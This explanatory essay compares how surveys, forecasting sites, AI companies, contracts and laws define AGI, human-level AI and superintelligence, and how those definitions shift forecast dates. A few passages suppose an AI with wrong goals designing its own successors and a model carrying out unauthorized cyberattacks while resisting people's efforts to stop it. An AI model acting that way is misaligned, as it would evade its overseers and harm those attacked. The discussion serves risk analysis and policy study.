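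Earlier polls worded the question differently. In a 2006 poll, AI researchers were asked when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence"; 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years and another 41 percent said "never". A year later, most of the 888 people who answered an online survey expected AI to surpass human-level intelligence within 50 years. The online respondents may have been more optimistic, but they were also asked about something easier to achieve, because a machine can surpass human intelligence without simulating every aspect of it.

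In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine able to do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050. The words "most" and "typical" make this a fairly low threshold, since a machine could qualify while being useless in a large minority of professions.

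### One abbreviation for several events

Later surveys kept the abbreviation HLMI but changed what it stood for. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. They defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They wanted to capture what people mean by "human-level AI" or "general AI", but their definition also requires machines to be cheaper than workers, so a machine that did every task better at twice a worker's wages would not qualify.

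In a 2019 survey, "HLMI" stood for "human-level machine intelligence". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the definition, which is met when machines can "collectively" do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. Because the machines are judged collectively, a large set of narrow programs could qualify even if none of them is general. The human standard doesn't rise over time because it is fixed at 2019.

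AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI to mean AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. This definition drops the condition about price and excludes physical work. Participants in the group's forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030.

| Year of survey | What machines must do | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
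| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2017 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2061 (AI experts), 2065 (robotics experts) |
| 2019 | Over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid person | 2059 |
| 2022 | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Same as 2016 | 2047 |

These results are now old, but they still help show how much the wording affected the answers. Grace and colleagues noted that their definition was more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, so Müller and Bostrom's should draw earlier dates, other things being equal. But when Toby Walsh reused Müller and Bostrom's wording for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), his experts gave slightly later dates than Grace's did. Grace's team described his question as "almost identical to ours". The result may be due to differences between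 the groups of experts, or many respondents may form a rough idea of "human-level AI" and date that, without weighing words such as "most" and "every".

### Two questions about nearly the same event

Besides HLMI, Grace's team asked some respondents to its surveys about "full automation of labor". The team defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor as the point when this is true of every occupation. For both questions in the 2023 survey, the team told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

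If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job made up of those tasks. Full automation should then be at least as likely as HLMI in any given year, and its 50 percent date should be no later. In the surveys, however, full automation had a lower probability and a later 50 percent date than HLMI.

| Survey | 50 percent date for HLMI | 50 percent date for full automation of labor | Gap |
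|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 figures. Of the 2,778 researchers in that survey, 1,714 forecast HLMI and 774 forecast full automation. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap between the two sets of forecasts, because the groups are large and three surveys found a similar gap.

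Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before dating full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job they expected to be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have changed their expectations.
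- Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have answered about when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction.

The first explanation seems weak by itself, because it would require many researchers to expect a disaster that held science back for decades. The others are plausible. The questions differed in several ways, so the surveys cannot separate the effects of those differences. A better experiment would change one thing at a time, for example by asking about full automation without the preceding questions about jobs.

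The jobs that respondents expected machines to take over last were most often in computer and mathematical work (91 answers). Three years later, programming and mathematics were among the things AI did best. So thinking about particular jobs may have led respondents to forecast later dates without making their forecasts more accurate.

The RAND review misdescribes this experiment in two ways. It gives Müller and Bostrom's definition as the one Grace's respondents saw. That would make the gap much less surprising, because doing most jobs as well as a typical person is far easier than doing every job better and more cheaply. The review also describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, although respondents were asked to consider only feasibility. If careful reviewers can make these mistakes, some busy respondents probably made them too.

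The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Half of the respondents in 2023 were given a probability and estimated the year by which HLMI would be that likely, while the other half were given a year and estimated the probability of HLMI by then. The 50 percent date was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's, although both groups used the same definition.

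The headline date of 2047 summarizes a wide spread of opinion, and many of the researchers would have rejected it. Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year when the average reached 50 percent. If half the respondents were sure that HLMI would exist by 2035 and the other half were sure that it would not exist before 2150, the average would reach 50 percent in 2035, a date that the second group considered impossible.

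### Questions that somebody has to settle

Forecasting sites need more definite events than surveys do, because somebody eventually has to decide which forecasts were right. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has separate questions about the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria for the harder question. A single system has to:

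- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges do their best to unmask it, using text, images and audio
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, when given a suitable robot body
- average at least 90 percent on a broad set of exam-style questions, with at least 75 percent in every subject
- solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try

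The system also has to be "unified", so that it can, for example, report on its progress while it builds the car. A bundle of separate programs, one for each test, would not qualify. This makes the question closer to one about general intelligence than most survey questions are. But the tests are known in advance, so passing them would show little about whether the system could learn something its developers had not prepared it for.

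The four criteria are also an odd mixture. A system that could do all the world's office work would fail if it could not handle small plastic parts. Meeting all four might still leave a system unable to do most jobs. The weaker question has easier tests, including a shorter Turing test and a test of working out what pronouns refer to.

The RAND review argues that questions on forecasting sites such as Metaculus probably produce earlier dates than surveys do, because the sites have to replace the broad idea of AGI with a few narrow tests, which are easier to pass. This is a good reason to give the criteria when quoting a Metaculus date for AGI.

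### One trajectory, three dates

An invented example shows how far apart forecast dates can be even when forecasters agree about the future. A system has four abilities, with scores of 160, 120, 80 and 50, where a person scores 100 on each. Every ability gains 10 points a year. When the weakest ability reaches 100, the system costs four times as much as a worker, and its cost then halves every year.

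| Year | Scores | Average | Cost compared with a worker | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160, 120, 80, 50 | 102.5 | Not specified | The average is above 100 |
| 5 | 210, 170, 130, 100 | 152.5 | 4 times | The weakest ability reaches 100 |
| 7 | 230, 190, 150, 120 | 172.5 | Equal | The system costs no more than a worker |

Three forecasters who foresaw all of this perfectly could give three different dates for AGI. One who lets strengths offset weaknesses would say year 0, one who requires human level in every ability would say year 5, and one who also requires the machine to cost no more than a person would say year 7. If each ability corresponded to a profession, a forecaster using Müller and Bostrom's "most professions" threshold would say year 2, when the third ability reaches 100.

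None of these dates depends on how general the system is, because it might be able to learn a fifth ability in year 0 or still be unable to learn one in year 7.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The most closely watched forecasts now come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027". Its main milestones concern AI research, and it defines them by the choices a company would make:

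- **Automated Coder.** AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** A company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI**, or TED-AI. AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

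The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are both human-level thresholds for a single line of work, and a system could reach them despite some weaknesses. If AI wrote code a hundred times faster than a company's engineers, the company might choose to keep the AI over the engineers, even if the engineers were better at a few tasks. TED-AI is much broader and comes closest to what most people mean by AGI, although its standard is top experts rather than typical people.

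These milestones are hard to connect to anything measurable. The group used to forecast the Automated Coder by extrapolating the length of software tasks AI could complete. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that it is unclear what length would be enough, or whether any would. By August they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

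The forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved sharply in November. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues calculate from these figures that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November.

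All the forecasters in the group now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

Most of the methods Lifland and colleagues used put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The earliest median, February 2027, comes from their full model when they keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speedup. The latest, mid-2028, comes from extrapolating self-reported productivity gains from AI. Some of the methods rely on the same METR estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. METR would not have been surprised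 if the true rate of progress had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The group published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, though it doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

The update also describes TED-AI both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. Taken literally, the second description includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery, so AI could meet it years after meeting the first.

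The table lists these forecasts alongside some others.

| Event | When people made the forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes software tasks that take an expert eight hours, with 80 percent success | Spring 2026 | 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts), 2037 (the public) |
| First weakly general AI, by a forecasting site's tests | By October 2026 | September 2027 |
| First general AI, by a forecasting site's tests | By October 2026 | November 2030 |
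| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | Probably 2027 |
| TED-AI | November 2026 | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |

The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting world events. All the rows give forecasts of when a capability will exist, not when it will transform the economy.

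Different definitions cannot explain all the disagreement in the table. An AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks could also complete an eight-hour software task, so the software milestone should come first. But the median expert in the spring put the software milestone at 2030, while the AI Futures Project thinks the much harder one may well happen before 2028. Some of this difference may reflect what people learned between spring and November, but the rest is disagreement about how fast AI is improving. The RAND review also finds that people in the same organization, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In Grace's 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74, though both groups answered the same question.

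The recent record favors people who expected faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of results. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were also too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In 2023, Grace's respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came after about three years. This is a good reason to distrust the 2047 date for HLMI, but a weaker reason to distrust forecasts of full automation, which also depends on physical work.

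Company forecasts also have gaps in their definitions. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls AGI in its title. The post quotes a description of powerful AI by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then tries to make the prediction precise enough to test. Redwood Research judged the prediction unlikely to come true, but did so before METR's estimate.

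### If progress is fast enough, do the definitions matter?

If AI improves very quickly, it may cross all the thresholds within a short time, and someone who confused two of them would be wrong by only a few months. Suppose every ability in the invented example gained 50 points a year instead of 10, and the cost later fell to a sixteenth each year instead of a half. The three dates would then be year 0, year 1 and halfway through year 2, and the seven-year spread would shrink to 18 months.

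Metaculus forecasts for weakly general AI and general AI have moved closer together. In October 2025, users expected general AI in June 2033, five years and eight months after the date they expected for weakly general AI (Anthony's 2020 Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*). A year later, the gap was three years and two months. The AI Futures Project thinks both the Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI could arrive in 2027.

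But the thresholds will be reached at about the same time only if the slowest requirement speeds up too. If the three strongest abilities in the example gained 100 points a year while the weakest gained 2, the weakest would not reach 100 until year 25, however high the average rose. Physical skill could delay Metaculus's general AI in this way, and companies' slowness to reorganize could delay effects on the economy. An AI that automates research might help with both, but how much is uncertain. Metaculus users expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, with a range from 8 months to nearly 10 years.

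The lowest and highest thresholds are also more than four years apart, however fast AI improves from now on. By Toner's account, ChatGPT was already clearly general in November 2022, and even the AI Futures Project does not expect TED-AI before 2027.

A gap of a few months can still matter to someone who has to act before a particular event. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or slow down before they build a Superhuman AI Researcher, because they fear that one with the wrong goals would design its successors. Someone who shared this fear but planned around the forecast date for TED-AI would act too late, even if both systems arrived in the same year.

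## Which meaning safety arguments, contracts and laws rely on

Some people fear that an AI able to do AI research, but with the wrong goals, would design its own successors. This could happen before machines match people at everything. Other arguments about the dangers of AI also depend on something more specific than AGI. The table lists four of them and what each one requires.

| Argument | What it needs | General intelligence? | Human level at everything? |
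|---|---|---|---|
| AI can be dangerous if it beats people in a few strategic domains | Superhuman skill in those domains | No | No |
| Comparing AI with people creates false expectations | A machine that is unlike people | No | No |
| AI will not stop improving at human level | Room for improvement beyond that level | No | No |
| AI that can do AI research matters more than AI that matches people at everything | Skill at AI research | Some | No |

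### Superiority in a few domains

Besides arguing that people are not general, Yampolskiy maintains that an AI doesn't have to be general to be dangerous. It only has to be superior to people "in a few strategic domains". He doesn't list the domains, but hacking and weapons design are obvious candidates. The restriction to strategic domains matters, because chess programs are also superhuman and threaten nobody.

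Hacking is now a real example of an ability that would be just as worrying in a program that could do nothing else. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when somebody opened a file. OpenAI concluded that the model could find and exploit such flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

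OpenAI prepares both for malicious people using its model for attacks and for the model carrying out attacks that nobody authorized. A narrow hacking program is enough for the first kind of attack. The second would take some general intelligence, at least if the model had to keep going when people tried to stop it, because it would meet obstacles that its developers had not prepared it for. Yampolskiy's claim is therefore strongest for misuse by people.

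### False expectations

The old LessWrong Wiki warns against comparing AI directly with people, partly because an AGI could have values very different from ours. It might see no point in many human activities and never try to do them well, so a low test score might not mean that it lacks the ability.

This argument concerns whether AI is human-like, not whether it is human-level. *Keep the Future Human* points out that an AI doesn't tire, can run faster on more hardware, and can be copied along with its expertise. A hospital has to train each human surgeon separately, but if it trained one surgical machine, it could have as many as it could afford to run. Someone who hears "human-level AI" may instead imagine a new colleague, who gets tired and can only be in one place at a time.

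The results of 2026 show that a machine that fails at simple errands can still be good at something hard. People easily assume otherwise because they expect abilities to come in the combinations they see in other people. A mathematician who can prove a famous theorem, for example, can usually also arrange a meeting.

The warning applies less strongly to language models. Genewein and colleagues note that learning from human writing seems to have taught these models to reason with human concepts to some degree. Comparing such a model with people can give a useful first guess about it, but each supposed similarity needs its own evidence.

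### Human level as a stopping point

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. Digital machines have advantages that grow with computing power. They can read several books in seconds, for example, and thousands of copies can share what each learns.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms triple what the same hardware can do. Together these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which the researchers round down to 10. After ten years at that rate, developers could run 10 billion copies of an AI for every copy they can run today, which is more copies than there are people on Earth. So even if no single machine became more intelligent than a person, groups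 of machines could become far more capable than any human organization.

In this argument, human level is one point on a scale, and the AI doesn't have to have general intelligence. The argument applies equally to chess programs, which kept improving after they reached the level of the world champion. But it doesn't show how far or how fast AI will go beyond people. If each further improvement took ten times as much effective computing power as the one before, and that power grew tenfold each year, there would be only one such improvement a year.

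One reason AI might plateau near human level is that models learn mostly from what people have written, and imitating people may not take them far beyond human ability. Genewein and colleagues reply that developers may get around a shortage of good data by letting AI systems learn from their own actions, in simulations and in the real world. This seems more promising in mathematics and programming, where AI can check its own work fairly easily, than in fields where good feedback is slow or expensive.

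### AI that does AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, the research produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. Genewein and colleagues explain that this loop could in theory lead to hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows.

Suppose that some measure of AI capability starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 percent a year. With ordinary exponential growth, the rate stays at 10 percent and the measure doubles about every seven years. With hyperbolic growth, the rate might rise in proportion to the measure:

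x(t) = 1 ÷ (1 − t/10)

where t is the number of years. The first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. The formula gives an infinite value after ten years, which is the mathematical meaning of "singularity".

Nothing physical would reach infinity. Genewein and colleagues say that natural systems usually slow down long before that, and that research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. The outcome depends on whether AI's contributions grow faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. They don't think anyone can reliably measure this yet.

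The argument depends on a machine that is good at AI research. Such a machine would have some general intelligence, because research involves unfamiliar problems, but it could be very bad at nursing or law. It might not even have to do all of the research, since Genewein and colleagues count AI that improves its successors' training data as part of the loop. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training.

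A machine that matched people at everything could also do AI research, so it could start the same loop. A machine that can do AI research but not everything else people do matters more only because it could come first.

### Does AGI imply a sudden takeoff?

"Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and a "hard" takeoff is a sudden one. Most people who debate its speed discuss computing power, the pace of research and similar evidence. Yampolskiy claims that the debate "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". His reasoning is roughly this:

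1. An AGI can learn anything that any agent can efficiently learn.
2. An AGI could therefore be superintelligent in each of the three ways that Bostrom describes: it could think like a faster human, work like a large group of humans, or do things that humans can't.
3. AGI and superintelligence are therefore the same thing.
4. There is no interval between them, so takeoff is sudden.

The first step is true only if AGI means universal learning ability. If an AGI is a machine that does most human work, or one that behaves intelligently in many domains, it may be unable to learn some of what a superintelligence can do. In that case, the argument can't be used to predict how soon superintelligence would follow. For example, Yampolskiy's conclusion combined with OpenAI's claim that AGI is here doesn't show that superintelligence is here too.

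Even on his own definition, the argument has gaps, because a system that can learn something may not have learned it yet. A universal learner might know very little when its builders first switch it on, and some subjects, such as the long-term effects of a drug, may take years to learn however clever the learner is.

The definition also leaves out the most important stage on the way to superintelligence, the one between human-level AI and AGI. Yampolskiy writes that the gap between people and AGI is far greater than the gap between AGI and superintelligence. Human-level AI could therefore exist for decades before anyone built an AGI in his sense. If "adult" meant a person of at least 80, no time would pass between adulthood and old age, but it would still take 80 years to reach old age.

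Genewein and colleagues use the same terms for stages that are far apart. They place AIXI, the ideal universal learner, even further along the scale and call it "Universal AI". *Keep the Future Human* uses a third set of names.

| A machine that | Yampolskiy | Genewein and colleagues | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches an average person at most mental tasks | Human-level AI | AGI | Weak AGI |
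| Matches top experts at nearly all mental tasks | Human-level AI | Between AGI and superintelligence | Full AGI |
| Outperforms large groups of experts at nearly everything | Not named separately | Superintelligence | Superintelligence |
| Can learn anything learnable | AGI, which equals superintelligence | Universal AI | Not named separately |

The transition from AGI to superintelligence could be fast, even though the two have separate names. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which could operate at the same time: larger versions of the same systems, new kinds of AI, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves AI. They think progress might keep accelerating, or might run into the limits of current methods by the end of the decade. Their definitions rightly leave the speed of the transition to be settled by evidence.

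### AGI in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

For several years, a declaration of AGI could have affected billions of dollars. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the resulting arrangement, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

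OpenAI's charter defined AGI by economically valuable work, but that definition was too vague for a contract. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

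The financial test depended on investors' terms as well as on what AI systems could do. If the early investors had negotiated a maximum return half as large, a system would have needed to generate only half the profit to count as AGI. The wording that Willison quotes also refers to the "ability" to generate the money, so OpenAI might have argued that a system qualified before it had earned anything. Some later accounts describe a different test. *Keep the Future Human*, for example, gives the $100 billion as revenue, which is much easier to reach because a company can have that much revenue and still lose money.

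Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) says that observers saw this power as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. A lower threshold for AGI would have favored OpenAI at Microsoft's expense.

Elon Musk, a third party, also had an interest in a low threshold. *Pathways to AGI* notes that he claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two of its variants had already achieved a form of AGI. If a court had agreed, Microsoft's right to use those models would have been in doubt.

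In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The panel would have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI alone, but the experts would still have needed a definition, and much depended on their verdict. The table compares the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced with those that Microsoft (2026) announced the following April.

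| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's license for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
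| Cloud services that can sell access to OpenAI's models | Only Microsoft's, until AGI | Any |

Suppose that, under the October terms, OpenAI owed Microsoft $5 billion a year until the panel verified AGI. If the panel did so in 2027 instead of 2030, OpenAI would save $15 billion, even if its systems were the same in both cases. *Pathways to AGI* argues that a threshold like this can reward companies for delay, for ambiguity about what their systems can do, and for letting definitions drift.

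The April 2026 announcement does not mention AGI, but it says the payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes Microsoft's business, reads it the same way. The full contract is not public, but the phrase is hard to read any other way. Neither company had announced a further change by December.

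OpenAI released Astra about four months after the April announcement. Axios reports that Greg Brockman presented his claim about AGI as a personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. His remark had no apparent effect on the contract under the April terms, whereas a formal declaration under the October terms would have sent the question to the panel and put Microsoft's payments at risk.

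AGI may still matter in OpenAI's agreement with Amazon. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of the money could depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or going public. GeekWire found two triggers in the filings that would oblige Amazon to invest the remaining money, a public offering and another that is blacked out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that the hidden trigger is not AGI. But his statement does not rule out a deal in which reaching AGI would require Amazon to invest more.

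### What company rules and laws use instead

OpenAI's safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, did affect Astra's release. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition refers to AGI or human-level AI.

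OpenAI decided that Astra met this threshold and delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It also restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It announced all this on September 1, 2026, two days before Brockman's remarks about AGI. The AGI label apparently had no practical consequences for the model.

State laws on advanced AI also use narrower criteria. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The risks it covers include expert-level help with making biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York will use the same revenue threshold from January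 2027. Large developers there will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar law in Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the idea of general intelligence. It defines a "general-purpose AI model" partly by "significant generality" and the ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but doesn't require the model to match human abilities. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Neither this law nor California's defines AGI, so regulators can apply both without deciding whether AGI exists.

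Computing power and revenue are much easier to check than AGI, but they are only rough guides to danger. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. If a model took 10²⁶ calculations to train, an equally capable one could take only a ninth as many two years later, well below California's threshold. A small company could also build a dangerous model before it had much revenue.

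Tests of particular capabilities are closer to what people fear, but they have problems too. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Companies also run many of these tests themselves and have an interest in the results. Still, a company that disputes such a test has to argue about what its model can do, and can't avoid that by redefining "AGI".

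### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, an executive order directed US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. Since 2020, federal law has defined AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. This definition covers spam filters, so agencies that follow the order might now call them "Super Intelligence".

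The order probably has little direct legal effect, because duties and powers still depend on the old definition, but it makes public debate harder to follow. A proposal to ban superintelligence normally concerns machines far more capable than people, yet a reader used to the government's term could think it would ban all AI. Somebody could also point out that agencies have used "Super Intelligence" safely for years, which would be true in the government's sense but irrelevant to the danger from the machines the proposal would ban.

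### The case for and against dropping "AGI"

One argument for dropping the term AGI is that it easily hides disagreement. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" could please someone who thinks AGI means a versatile chatbot and alarm someone who thinks it means a machine that can run a company alone, though neither would know what he was claiming. *Pathways to AGI* calls companies' definitions "political instruments" and argues that a company's choice of definition affects what other people measure and which problems the company can put off. A vague definition can also be worth money, as the history of the Microsoft agreement shows.

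On the other side, *Keep the Future Human* says that AGI has become more important without becoming better defined. It keeps the term but divides it into weak, partial and full versions, arguing that society needs names, even crude ones, for the levels at which AI's effects change. Companies are openly trying to build machines that could do most of people's mental work, and the public needs a way to talk about this before it happens. "AI" is too broad, since it includes spam filters, and "a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations" means nothing to most people. OpenAI has also promised since 2018 to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and holding the company to that promise would be harder without the word.

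Replacing the term might not help much either, because some people will probably want to stretch the meaning of any word for such an important prospect. Survey researchers have used "HLMI" for several different thresholds, and "superintelligence" now has an extremely broad official definition in Washington.

How precisely AGI must be defined depends on what the term is used for. Genewein and colleagues describe AGI and superintelligence only roughly, because the two are so far apart that the exact boundaries hardly affect their argument. But a contract that ends payments when AGI arrives needs a definite test, so that the parties can tell whether payments are still due.
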